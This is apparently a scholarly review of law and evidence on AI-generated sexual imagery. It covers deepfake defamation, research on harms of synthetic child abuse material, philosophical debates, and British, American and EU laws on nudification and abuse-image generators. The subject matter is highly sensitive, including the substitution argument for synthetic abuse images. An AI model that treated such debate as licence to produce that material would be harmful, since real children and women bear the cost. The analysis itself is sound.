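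A picture can convey a false statement too. In *Kiesau v. Bantz* (2004), a man had altered a photograph of a sheriff's deputy so that she appeared to be exposing her breasts, and emailed it to other people. The Iowa Supreme Court treated this as libel. In *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* (*Michigan Law Review*, 2026), Ross argues that pornographic deepfakes will often meet the basic requirements of defamation because they falsely convey that a woman posed nude or took part in pornography, which tends to damage her reputation.

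Ross's main concern is that a judge might dismiss the claim to avoid endorsing a prejudice. Some courts ask whether a statement *should* lower a person in the eyes of the community, as well as whether it would, and posing nude arguably shouldn't. Ross warns that this progressive-sounding approach has drawbacks, because a victim can suffer profound harm to her reputation however unreasonable her neighbours are. Fault is also easier to establish than it was for chatbots, because a person who puts a woman's face on someone else's body knows that the scene never happened.

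A label saying that an image is fake usually defeats a defamation claim, as Sobel noted in arguing that deepfake laws don't regulate facts. Such a label is much more specific than a chatbot's disclaimer. A warning that answers may contain mistakes leaves the reader unsure whether Walters embezzled money, whereas "this image is fake" denies what the picture appears to show.

The House of Lords considered such a case in *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995). A tabloid had printed pictures of two soap-opera actors' faces on the bodies of pornographic models, under a sensational headline. The article below explained that the makers of a computer game had produced the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The judges accepted that many people would look only at the headline and pictures, but held that an ordinary reader reads enough to learn the truth, so the actors lost. German courts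 make more allowance for people who read only the front page. The Munich judges took a similar approach when they held Google responsible for a summary that users could have checked.

The label's placement therefore matters. A caption in small print may not prevent a lifelike picture from conveying a false claim, while a large watermark across the image probably would. Someone who crops out the watermark and reposts the picture publishes a new statement without the denial. If he saw the original label, the victim can prove that he knew the statement was false.

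## Evidence and arguments for defining content by its effects

If making a picture harmed nobody, a ban on it has to be justified by the picture's later effects or by the claim that it is wrong even if it harms nobody. Supporters of such bans often fail to separate four claims: that the picture harms the person it shows, that it harms other children or women by changing how people think or act, that it obstructs the police, and that it is wrong in itself. Each claim needs a different kind of support and would justify a different law.

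*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) lists seven actual or potential harms. Portnoff works for Thorn but wrote in a personal capacity. The table sets out whether each harm would remain if the pictures were fully synthetic.

| Harm | Would it occur if the picture showed no identifiable child? |
|---|---|
| Depicting real children, including known victims of abuse | No |
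| Coercion, grooming and sexual extortion | Grooming could, but extortion with a fabricated picture usually relies on the victim's likeness |
| Making abuse seem normal | Yes, if the pictures change attitudes |
| Drawing new people into offending | Yes, if the pictures change conduct |
| Teenagers making pictures of their peers | No |
| Making it harder to find and protect real victims | Yes, if the picture is lifelike |
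| A trade in the images and in the models that make them | Yes, if the trade raises demand for real images |

The best evidence concerns harms that need an identifiable child. For the others, the table mostly says "if".

### Harm to the person shown

In a 2025 Thorn survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people in them. The survey measured opinions about harm, but victims also report humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image, even when the picture is entirely synthetic.

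People have used AI tools to generate new images of known victims, so someone whose abuse ended years ago may learn that fabricated images of her now exist alongside the records of her actual abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that this could distort survivors' memories of the abuse. They say it is too early to know whether the trauma has a distinct pattern, but they think the known effects of circulating real images, such as shame and post-traumatic stress, are almost certain to persist.

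A fabricated picture can also do harm before anybody else has seen it. Of the reports of financial sexual extortion in which the tactics were clear, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual imagery of the child. The threat works because the child expects other people to believe the picture, or to enjoy it even if they don't.

Other people's reactions can add to the injury. In *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, Le and Döring (2026) analysed Reddit discussions started by victims, perpetrators and bystanders. Many replies were supportive, but others played down the harm or showed more interest in the technology. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) studied the accounts of both victims and perpetrators and warned that minimising the harm may weaken prevention efforts.

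This evidence is strong enough to support laws against sharing, or threatening to share, fabricated pictures of real people. It gives less support to punishing someone who makes such a picture and keeps it secret, because the distress comes from knowing about the picture or from what others do with it. It can't support a ban on pictures that don't depict a particular real person.

### Harm to other children

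The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, says that AI-generated material increases the risk of contact offending, meaning physical abuse. If researchers could establish this, it would be the strongest reason to ban fully synthetic images.

A figure from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) seems to support it. Of the people federal courts sentenced for possession in fiscal year 2019, 43.9% had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or at the same time as that offence. Including offenders guilty of receiving or distributing images raises the figure to 48.0%, or 643 of 1,340. The *Anderegg* judges quoted the 43.9% in a footnote, reproduced by Law.co, but described the research as a whole as inconclusive.

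"Aggravating conduct" includes not only abusing a child but also earlier image offences, sending pornography to minors, and attempts to meet undercover officers posing as children. The Commission also counted arrests, allegations and admissions. By that count, 29.3% of the 1,340 had committed a contact offence against a minor, and 11.1% had a conviction for one.

Even a perfect count would not show that the images caused the abuse. The conduct came before the image offence or alongside it, so some of these people may have abused a child before they looked at an image. A sexual interest in children could also have led them to do both. The Commission had no comparison group of similar people who did not view such material, and its data covered only offenders whom the police had caught. If detectives investigating a man for abuse search his computer and find images, he enters the statistics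 because of the abuse. A correlation is enough to help judges tell more dangerous offenders from less dangerous ones, which was the Commission's aim, but not to predict what would happen if synthetic images, which the 2019 data did not examine separately, became legal or illegal.

*Child Pornography Offender Behavior*, a chapter of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2012 review of the research on causation, concludes that viewing abuse images is correlated with other sexual offending, but that most studies suggest viewing alone does not cause it when other risk factors are absent. The main risk factors are deviant sexual beliefs and antisocial tendencies. One study of sexual fantasies explains why the direction of causation is hard to establish. Fantasies may encourage people to act, people may fantasise about what they have already done, or something else, such as a strong sex drive, may produce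 both.

Estimates of how many image offenders had also abused children vary widely. A Swiss study of 231 offenders found that 1% had previous convictions for contact offences, whereas a study of 155 men in a prison treatment programme reported that 85% had committed such offences. Much of the disagreement comes from how offences are counted. A meta-analysis of 24 studies found that about one in eight image offenders had committed contact offences according to official records, and about one in two according to their own accounts.

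The review also found that the images might affect some people more than others. More frequent pornography use was associated with more reoffending among offenders already at high risk, but not among those at low risk, so an average across all users could hide a serious effect on a few of them.

*Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* surveyed 1,546 people searching for abuse material on the dark web. Of these, 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing such material, and 58% had feared that viewing it might lead them to sexual acts. The viewing came before the reported attempts at contact, but this does not show that the viewing caused them. The respondents had also chosen to answer a survey called "Help us to help you", which probably appealed to people already worried about their behaviour.

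### Studies of synthetic and fictional material

Researchers have only begun to study synthetic images separately from real ones. In a 2025 conference poster, *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same*, Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin compared 2,949 users of a darknet forum for people attracted to children. Of these, 1,177 said they viewed only fictional material, such as AI-generated or animated images, 1,760 said they viewed both fictional and real material, and 12 said they viewed only real material.

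| Self-reported behaviour | Fictional only | Fictional and real |
|---|---|---|
| Offline sexual contact with a child | 0.5% | 7.9% |
| Sexual conversations with a child online | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| A charge for a sexual offence | 0.8% | 3.3% |

These numbers are evidence against the idea that anyone who views fictional material is about to abuse a child, but they do not show that fictional material prevents abuse. The people who viewed both fictional and real material were more attracted to children, held more beliefs that excuse offending, and were more likely to know someone who had real images, so they might have been more dangerous whatever they watched. The researchers also surveyed everyone only once, so someone who viewed only fiction then could have moved on to real images later. About 42% of the fictional-only group rated their inclination to watch pornography showing a real child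 above the lowest point on a five-point scale.

Nearly everyone who viewed real images of abuse also viewed fictional ones, so fiction had not replaced the real material for these users. It might still have reduced how much real material they sought, which the survey did not measure. The poster also groups cartoons with AI images, so it can't show the effect of lifelike images alone.

A separate worry concerns people who start with legal pornography. In *Crossing the Line*, De Roos and Willkomm (2026) asked 228 men from the general population how their viewing had changed. Relative to how much the men watched, escalation was greatest for more extreme and niche material. They suggest that the growth in abuse-image offences may reflect this kind of escalation more than a growth in sexual interest in children. If so, synthetic images could serve as an intermediate step, but a single survey can't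 establish that one kind of viewing caused the next. In *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, D'Urso and Giuliani (October 2026) still called it uncertain whether online offenders differ meaningfully from people who physically abuse children.

### The substitution argument

The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri argued in 2018 that sexual material made without a real child may not be inherently harmful, and that some people could use it instead of committing an offence. They wrote before today's image generators existed, but others have since applied the argument to AI.

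The best version of the argument starts from the fact that some people have a sexual interest in children that they did not choose and that no law will remove. Suppose such a person makes pictures of children who do not exist, using a generator trained without any abuse images. No child suffers in the making. Some users would otherwise look at records of real abuse, and a few would otherwise abuse a child. If the synthetic pictures divert even a small share of them, some children are spared, and a law that punishes both kinds of picture equally removes a reason to choose the one without a victim. The argument holds only if the pictures prevent more abuse than they cause, but it does not require that they be good for their users or that most users be dangerous.

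Population studies, including one by Diamond and colleagues in 2011, found that wider access to pornography, including abuse images, sometimes coincided with lower rates of sexual offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that these were natural experiments, in which researchers could not control what else was changing. *Self reported desistance and help seeking approaches of child sexual offenders* (2025), an Australian Institute of Criminology study of posts on a darknet forum, found users who said they viewed abuse material to avoid contact offending. Viewing it harms the children in the images, and none of these users could know what they would have done without it. In its 2012 review, the Sentencing Commission considered such a cathartic effect unlikely for the vast majority of offenders.

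Ó Ciardha and colleagues dispute the comparison with harm reduction for drug users. A clinic gives patients measured doses under supervision, whereas people with an image generator can privately make unlimited material tailored to their fantasies. They expect users to build tolerance and seek out more extreme or real images. They also cite an Internet Watch Foundation report in which some forum users discussed deliberately using AI images as a "gateway" to real ones for people who had not offended. They conclude that the claim that the material is harmless is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence.

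Several of their objections concern the material now in circulation, which often shows real children or comes from models trained on abuse images. The best version of the substitution argument excludes such material. Their point about escalation does apply to that version, but the evidence for escalation is also thin, and they concede that there is little evidence that beliefs minimising harm lead people to offend. They also allow that a "carefully controlled form of synthetic material", which they distinguish from AI-generated CSAM, might help some individuals avoid offending, provided that it could not depict real children and that researchers studied it under strict standards.

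The two sides may both be right about particular people. Suppose 1,000 people start using synthetic images. As a result, twenty of them stop viewing real images, and thirty who would never have viewed real images start. The twenty can truthfully report that synthetic images helped them, but the overall effect is harmful. If the numbers were reversed, banning synthetic images would be harmful overall. Nobody has a good estimate of either number. Researchers could hardly assign people at random to view such material, so the most useful study would probably follow the same users for years and record whether they viewed real or synthetic images first.

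### Harm to investigations

Lifelike synthetic images can harm real children even if they don't influence viewers, because they hamper investigations, as the government argued in *Anderegg*. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that some offenders have begun claiming that genuine evidence of abuse is synthetic. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of sexual psychology, so it is easier to test than claims about how the images affect viewers.

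The argument that lifelike images confuse investigators also supports a narrower law, which would ban images that people could mistake for photographs or require people to mark them. Cartoons don't confuse investigators, and lifelike images don't either if they reliably show their origin. The argument is weaker against someone who never shares his images, although the police would still have to sort through them if they searched his computer.

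### Levy on inequality

When evidence of harm is inconclusive, philosophers have looked for a wrong that does not depend on that evidence. Levy (2002), in *Virtual child pornography*, reviewed the evidence that virtual images harm actual children and found it "at best, inconclusive". He still thought the images objectionable. He argued, roughly, that an adult and a child are never equals, so any sexual depiction of a child presents inequality as arousing. In a sexist society, he argued, this contributes to the subordination of women, so child pornography harms women whether or not the child exists.

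Stephanie Patridge replies, as Benn reports, that this explains the wrong only indirectly, because it doesn't show how the images wrong children. Someone who learns that a neighbour collects such pictures is unlikely to think first of their effect on adult women. Levy's argument also relies on an empirical claim, since its second step predicts an effect on society, and nobody has measured how much virtual child pornography contributes to sexism. If that step is sound, it would also count against much legal adult pornography that presents inequality as arousing. The Internet Watch Foundation found that 97% of the illegal AI-generated images it assessed in 2025 showed girls, which supports Levy's view that the material is connected to sexism, but his reasoning is harder to apply to the other 3%.

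### Luck's gamer's dilemma

In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck asked why people who happily kill characters in video games would be appalled by a game in which the player simulates abusing a child. The usual defence of virtual murder is that nobody really dies, but nobody is really abused in the other game either. Unless the two acts differ in some other morally relevant way, both are permissible or both are wrong. Luck called this the gamer's dilemma. He considered several possible differences and found none satisfactory. One was that players usually kill in order to win and not because they enjoy killing, but a designer could make either act a means of winning.

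Christopher Bartel answered in 2012 that simulated child abuse is itself a form of child pornography, while simulated murder is not. But he drew on Levy to explain why child pornography is wrong when no child takes part, so his answer has the same weaknesses as Levy's argument. Another possible answer is that sexual depictions are usually meant to arouse desire for what they show, whereas a shooting game is not usually meant to make anyone want to kill. This seems to be a real difference, but the answer relies on a prediction about desire, so it depends again on the inconclusive research.

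### Öhman on private fantasy

Carl Öhman, whom Malbas (2019), in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma*, interviewed about the idea, raised a similar problem for pictures of real adults. Three statements each seem plausible:

1. It is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent.
2. It is not wrong to have a private sexual fantasy about her without her consent.
3. If the maker never shows the deepfake to anyone, it does not differ from the fantasy in any way that matters morally.

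These claims can't all be true. Öhman resolves the conflict by considering the practice as a whole instead of the single private act. Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly depicts women, and he argues that consuming it, unlike fantasy in general, plays a part in their "social degradation".

Benn objects that such arguments explain how deepfakes harm women as a group but not what complaint the woman in a particular picture has. Other critics would reject the third statement because a file, unlike a fantasy, can leak, and its maker may change his mind about keeping it private. Ó Ciardha and colleagues make this point about teenagers, who can now turn a passing thought about a classmate into something that the whole school might see. This risk is a good reason for a law to treat pictures differently from thoughts, but it does not explain why a picture that its maker deleted a minute later would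 have wronged anyone.

### Benn on consent

Benn tries to explain exactly that, without predicting any consequences. Her argument has five steps:

1. Whether an act is permissible and whether it is permissible to make a picture of it are separate questions. A couple who consent to sex in a rented flat have not consented to the hidden camera.
2. Making a pornographic photograph of someone requires that person's consent.
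3. The requirement arises because the photograph is *of* that person, either because she is recognisable in it or because light from her body helped to cause it. Benn calls the causal link a "material connection".
4. Both links can survive editing. Photographers have always altered their pictures, and adding a filter to a pornographic photograph would not remove the need for consent.
5. Adding sexual content to an innocent photograph turns it into pornography, so it creates a need for consent that the original did not have.

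Making a pornographic deepfake of an adult without her consent therefore wrongs her, even if she never finds out. Because children cannot consent, making one of a child always wrongs the child. Benn thinks the lack of consent captures the problem better than defamation or privacy does, because a picture of a child being abused does not show the child doing anything shameful, and a deepfake made from a public photograph reveals nothing private.

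The main difficulty is deciding how far the material connection extends. Reviewers asked about someone who leaves a handprint in wet paint that a stranger later uses in a pornographic image. Benn replies that a person might reasonably object even to that, but she accepts that the link would probably be too weak if an editor took only one pixel of skin colour from a photograph. She leaves the exact limit to future research. Whether anyone can object on this basis to AI-generated pornography depends largely on that limit. If the connection never breaks, Benn notes, everyone whose photographs helped to train a model could object to any pornography it generates. If it breaks when the model blends millions of photographs, no one's consent is missing from a fully synthetic image.

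Her argument is therefore strongest for the pictures that victim-based laws already cover. It also gives a sensible answer for accidental lookalikes. Benn borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill as it crawls across sand. The ant has never seen Churchill, so the lines do not depict him. Likewise, a generated face that matches a stranger's by coincidence would not be a picture of her, although people who know her might treat it as one, and it could harm her just as much.

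### Whose harm, how likely, and who decides

A rule that asked courts to judge the effects of each picture would work fairly well for harm to the person shown. She can testify, and the Take It Down Act already lets prosecutors prove actual harm to an adult victim. The rule would be unworkable for harm to other children. A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular file made the defendant, or somebody he sent it to, more likely to abuse a child, and none of the research supports such a finding about an individual. A legislature has to judge the effects of a whole class of pictures in advance. Those effects are the reason for the law, but the definition that courts apply has to describe the class by what the pictures show (output-based) or how people make them (production-based).

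The legislature would also have to decide what to compare synthetic images with. They might be worse for children than no images but better than real ones, in which case the right policy depends on what users would do under a ban. A fair estimate of their harm would subtract the abuse they prevent from the abuse they cause.

Since the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A government relying on today's studies would probably satisfy the standard in *Osborne*, where a reasonable belief that the ban would protect children was enough, but not the stricter one in *Ashcroft*. Ó Ciardha and colleagues would put the burden on those who say the material is harmless, which makes sense if the worst mistake is to leave a child unprotected. American free-speech law puts it on the government, because a mistaken ban sends people to prison for pictures that hurt nobody.

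Judges are not well placed to settle the science. The *Anderegg* panel relied on its own "nonexhaustive perusal" of the literature. A specialist agency could fund long-term studies, review the evidence at fixed intervals and license the controlled research that Ó Ciardha and colleagues would allow. But if the agency could also ban pictures based on their predicted effects, it would be a censor, and people might not know whether a file was legal until the agency had ruled on it. A legislature could avoid this by defining the banned class in the statute and asking the agency only to report whether the evidence still supports the ban.

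## Laws that define the image generator instead of the image

Destroying an illegal picture achieves little if its maker can generate another in seconds. The British government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's count of 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies about 13 videos the year before. The charity also found a web page linking to models that specialised in the likenesses of 128 named victims.

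Legislators in Britain, the EU and several American states have therefore started to ban the tools as well as the pictures. Software that can make illegal pictures can usually make many legal ones too, so legislators have to decide which tools to ban. Some have chosen tools made for abuse, while others have chosen any tool that performs a particular function, whatever its maker intended.

### Tools made or adapted for abuse images

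The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a small add-on file as well as a website. Older English offences already prohibit the images themselves, which range from pseudo-photographs to obscene cartoons. The maximum sentence is five years.

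This test depends on why somebody made or adapted the tool, which is a fact about the tool's history. Parliament had freed prosecutors from proving how a picture was made, but they now have to prove a similar fact about the software. Skala's problem also arises here, because if two people produced identical model files, one to make abuse images and the other for an innocent reason, only the first person's file would be illegal.

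The possessor's plans don't determine whether a generator is illegal. A man who downloads an ordinary image generator intending to make abuse images with it does not yet possess an illegal generator, although he commits a different offence once he makes one of those images. Someone who keeps a model that another person adapted for abuse can be guilty even if he never runs it. He has a defence if he can prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, or that somebody sent it to him without being asked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The operator of a website that hosts other people's models is not liable for hosting a file without knowing what it was, provided the operator removes it promptly on finding out.

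The government says in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. But a court will apply the Act, and its wording is somewhat broader. "Facilitating" could cover a component that makes no pictures by itself. Still, knowing that some users will misuse a general model does not mean the company releasing it made it for creating abuse images, so the reassurance seems sound for ordinary developers.

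Most of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes effect only when a minister appoints a date. According to its annotated text, neither the offence nor a related change to the law on "paedophile manuals" was in force in late August 2026. Possessing written advice on abusing children is already a crime, and the change would extend that crime to advice on making pseudo-photographs.

### Nudification tools and the reasonable person

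*Nudification* means using software to remove or alter the clothing in an innocent picture of somebody. Mai and colleagues cite a report that websites offering it get over 40 million unique visitors a month. The British offence for tools that make intimate images of adults has been in force since June 29, 2026, and differs in several ways from the one for tools that make abuse images.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person must not make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Possession is not an offence, and the maximum sentence is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that this was what the maker was doing, so the prosecutor does not have to show what the maker privately intended. Someone who sincerely thinks of his app as a fashion tool could be convicted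 if his advertisements and menus would make a reasonable person think it was for generating such images. Mai and colleagues describe the British approach as based on intent, which fits the offence for abuse images better than this one.

An app that makes nude pictures of people counts as a generator even if everyone pictured agrees, but its maker has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent. The maker of an app for adults who want such pictures of themselves would presumably have to check that the person in the photograph was the user. The offence for generators of child sexual abuse images has no equivalent defence because a child cannot consent.

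Ministers have described this offence more broadly than the Act does. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) introduced the clause as a "ban on nudification tools", and the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* refers to any tool that "can generate" the images. If that were the test, the maker of nearly every capable image generator would need the defence. The Act's phrase "for use as" is narrower, though the reasonable-person test leaves its limits uncertain. In October 2026 the Home Office published guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*. When Mai and colleagues wrote in November, there had been no prosecutions under the British or American laws on generators to show how courts would interpret them.

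### Design, sole intent and function in American states

US federal law has no offence aimed at image generators, but Mai and colleagues compare three state laws that use quite different tests.

Tennessee's HB 0769 comes closest to the British law on abuse images. It punishes people who knowingly possess, distribute or produce a tool or service designed to create CSAM. It therefore requires the prosecutor to prove knowledge, instead of requiring the defendant to prove ignorance as the British law does.

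The 2025 Texas statute, the Responsible AI Governance Act, requires a *sole* intent, and it covers intimate images of adults as well as CSAM. The word "sole" strongly protects general-purpose developers, but it may also protect some developers who intend abuse. Read literally, the statute would not cover a developer who wants customers to make both legal pornography and abuse images, because he has two intentions. Any developer could try to avoid the law by adding a lawful feature. A court might disregard a feature that was obviously a pretence, but it would have to decide how much lawful use the developer really wanted.

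Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service, whatever its purpose, from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, doing it for them, or advertising that service. The law exempts services that require the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator". It therefore allows a painting program that a trained artist could use to make a convincing nude, but prohibits a program that makes one with a single click.

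This exception reflects how AI has made fake nudes easier to produce. Skilled retouchers could always make them, but few people had the skill and each picture took time. A program may lose its exemption if an update reduces a difficult edit to a one-line request, even though a skilled user could already make the same edit with it. It is unclear whether writing and revising an elaborate prompt counts as individualised skill, and a company would have trouble predicting what a court would decide.

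The choice between purpose and function affects many services. In a 2026 study that Mai and colleagues review, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng tried to use 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images. Seventy percent allowed it, and the other 30% had some guardrail that blocked the request. Face swaps also have innocent uses, such as jokes and film effects, so a prosecutor might struggle to show that one of the services that allowed it was designed for abuse. Minnesota's prosecutors would have an easier case, if the result counted as nudifying an identifiable person. The refusals are relevant in Britain because they suggest that blocking such requests is a reasonable step for a company to take.

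The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that sell and use AI systems. According to the European Commission, an amendment to the Act that bans nudification apps began to apply on December 2, 2026. The amendment also covers AI-generated child abuse material. The Act is enforced mainly through fines on businesses, so member states still need their own criminal laws to imprison individuals.

### An editor, an add-on and a combination

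The table applies the British and American tests to three cases. The first is a general image editor that people can misuse. The second is an add-on specialised for making illegal sexual images. The third is a pair of components that are harmless separately but can produce illegal images together.

| Law | General editor | Specialised add-on | Two harmless components |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, abuse images | Not covered | Covered | Probably covers a person who combines them for abuse, but not their original makers |
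| UK, intimate images | Depends on what a reasonable person would think it was for | Covers making and supplying it, but not possession | Probably covers a person who combines them for that use |
| Tennessee, abuse images | Not covered | Covered, if the defendant knew | Uncertain, because nobody designed either component for abuse |
| Texas | Not covered | Covered if the developer had no other aim and an add-on counts as an AI system | Covers a person who develops or distributes the combination solely for that purpose |
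| Minnesota | Covered if it lets users nudify identifiable people without much skill | Covers a service that offers it, but perhaps not a file that takes skill to use | Covers a service that offers the combination |

The main disadvantage of Minnesota's approach is that a company can break the law with a general-purpose image editor that nearly all of its customers use innocently. The main advantage is that the law holds the company responsible, and the company can usually prevent the harm. A victim is no better off because the program used to undress her in a photo also has innocent uses.

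The purpose tests were written for specialised add-ons. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 model variants on public hosting platforms that can generate non-consensual images of individuals. Minnesota's law is weaker against these add-ons because it regulates services, and someone who can install and configure such a file himself may fall within the exception for skill.

Combinations of models and tools are difficult to classify because most of these laws assume that a single object contains the ability to do harm. Mai and colleagues describe investigators who seize a device with several models and tools, none of which is clearly an illegal generator. British prosecutors could argue that the owner "made" a new thing by putting them together, but they would need evidence that he did so and why. If the components sit in separate folders, it is unclear whether he possesses one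 illegal thing or several legal ones. Researchers can't yet measure how much each part contributes to the result, so expert evidence may not settle the question.

### Capability and intent

General-purpose models can produce explicit images too, so a seized model's capability is poor evidence of intent. If investigators find no prompts, file names or advertisements that reveal its purpose, the most promising approach is to show that the model is *specialised*, meaning adapted towards illegal images more than innocent purposes would explain. Mai and colleagues examine several ways to measure specialisation and find none ready for use in deciding a criminal case.

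One approach is to look for illegal pictures in the training data. Even if tests for whether a model was trained on a particular picture become reliable, the investigator has to know which picture to look for. A newer technique tests whether a model learned from images of a particular person. For intimate images, that may not be enough, because a model trained on a woman's holiday photographs might be harmless. The prosecutor may have to show that the developer combined her likeness with sexual material, and researchers do not yet know how to test for that.

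Another approach examines the model without generating pictures. Researchers have fed random noise through models with add-ons attached and trained a classifier to recognise, from the models' internal responses, add-ons specialised for abuse images. This lets a hosting platform screen files without creating anything illegal, but it can't identify a particular victim. If a woman suspects that a model on the platform generates nude images of her, the obvious test is to generate pictures and compare them with her photograph, which risks making more of the images she wants to stop. Checking only for celebrities would miss many victims. In one study of nudification on the forum 4chan, 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

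Investigators could also measure *propensity*, which is how readily a model produces illegal material compared with other content. If one model generates sexual images for 1% of neutral requests and another does so for 60%, the second leans towards sexual content, but its developer may have been making legal pornography. Methods for measuring propensity come from psychological testing, and researchers have mostly tried them on language models.

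The last measure is *uplift*, or how much easier a tool makes it to produce such images. Hacker and Holweg have proposed that legal responsibility for a fine-tuned model should depend on whether the fine-tuning added a harmful capability that the original model lacked. That would sensibly divide responsibility between the two developers, but uplift is a poor guide to intent. An add-on sold for making abuse images might provide almost no uplift if the original model could already make them, while one that improves anatomical accuracy for medical illustrators might provide a lot.

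These measures could still help a jury when combined with other evidence. A model that strongly tends to produce abuse images is much harder to explain innocently if it also came from a forum for people who trade them. Nobody has established how much specialisation would be enough by itself, and no court has had to choose a threshold.

### Are a model's weights a collection of images?

New offences might be unnecessary if an image generator already counted as the images it can make. British and American rules treat data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image itself, so people can't avoid a possession charge by compressing their files. Mai and colleagues quote the US Justice Department's guidance, which includes "data that can be converted into a visual image". A model's weights are data, and a computer can use them to produce images.

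However, a zip file is a weak analogy for an image generator. A zip file contains everything specific to the picture inside it, and opening it returns the same picture every time. A model's output also depends on the user's prompt and the random starting noise, so the model may not contain any particular picture before someone uses it.

If being able to produce an abuse image counted as possessing it, anyone with a capable general-purpose generator might possess an enormous number of illegal images. This danger is greater under English law, where any realistic image of an imaginary child can be an illegal pseudo-photograph, than under a definition that requires a real child. Under that definition, a prosecutor must first say which picture the model contains before connecting it with a real child.

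The argument is stronger when a model has memorised a particular abuse photograph and will reproduce it on request. The model then works more like a compressed file, at least for that photograph, and the Munich court used similar reasoning about songs. Mai and colleagues note that policy discussions in privacy and copyright treat an image as recoverable only if recovering it is easy. Near copies are rare in large image models but may be more common in small add-ons. One group of researchers partly reconstructed training images of a person from an add-on's weights alone. However, a blurred approximation might not meet the legal definition of the image, and the defendant would also need to know what the file contained.

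The British government evidently did not want to rely on this argument. It created a new offence because, according to the factsheet, models fine-tuned for abuse were not already illegal. A new offence is a more honest solution than stretching the definition of an image. It lets Parliament limit the offence to tools made for abuse, while a court that treated all weights as images would have no obvious way to exempt general-purpose models.

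### Testing a model without committing an offence

Before releasing a model, a careful developer would want to know whether it can produce abuse images. The most direct test is to prompt it for one, but if the model produces one, the tester may have created illegal material.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes a *technology testing defence*, which allows a minister to authorise people to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to test whether it can be used that way. The Act treats purpose and capability as separate questions, which people debating generators often confuse. The minister can attach conditions to the authorisation, charge fees and make it a crime to break the conditions.

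The minister's power to create the defence came into force on June 29, 2026, but the minister has not used it, so developers cannot yet rely on the defence. Mai and colleagues reported in November that the defence was not yet operational. The list of offences to which it can apply includes possessing an abuse-image generator and creating an intimate image without consent, but not making or supplying a nudification tool. Most testers only use the tool and would not need protection from that offence, but a laboratory that adapts a model for an experiment or sends it to another laboratory might. It could try to rely on a separate defence for work to prevent or investigate crime, and the minister can add offences to the list.

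The United States has no testing exemption. Developers and researchers there use substitutes, such as adult nudity in place of CSAM, or images of consenting adults in place of images of victims. The results may not apply to the prohibited content, because a model may represent it differently. A company could test in good faith, find no problem, and release a model that produces abuse images. This would weaken any American law that expected developers to take reasonable precautions, since they can't lawfully check whether the most important one works.

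An exemption for testers lets them create material that is illegal because lawmakers consider its existence harmful, and a poorly secured laboratory could leak it. These risks are good reasons to license testers and restrict what they keep, but less convincing reasons to have no exemption, because offenders will test the models anyway.

### When a user makes the image

The provider of a legal tool may still be liable for what a user makes with it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this under German law. Computer scientists wrote scenarios in which a user deliberately generates CSAM, varying details such as whether the model was downloadable and how well its developer had restricted it. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios separately and then resolved their differences. They had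 no court decisions on these facts to rely on, so their conclusions are expert interpretation.

The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime, but only if they acted intentionally. In German law, intent can include recognising a risk and accepting it, so a provider need not want anyone to make abuse images, but carelessness is not enough. Only individuals can commit crimes under German law, so the people at risk of prosecution are independent developers, researchers and companies' legal representatives, and generally not employed programmers.

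Whether the provider accepted the risk depends mostly on its precautions. If it used state-of-the-art safeguards and reduced the danger to a tolerable level, a conviction for aiding is unlikely. Weak safeguards or none may show that it knowingly accepted the danger. A stated purpose that includes nudity can also help prove intent. Technical expertise can count against a provider too, because an expert is less able to claim that it didn't expect misuse.

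Terms of use that forbid abuse images give no protection by themselves. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that the prohibition may even show that the provider foresaw the problem and accepted it. It seems doubtful that the prohibition shows acceptance, because a provider that also works to block the images has foreseen the risk without accepting it. The warning therefore applies mainly to a provider that wrote the rule and did nothing else.

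A provider's liability can grow after a user has made an image. If the provider learns that its service is storing an abuse image, it must block or remove it without delay. A provider that knowingly lets users share such images may be helping to distribute them, and one that knowingly sells a collection of user images containing CSAM could be a main offender.

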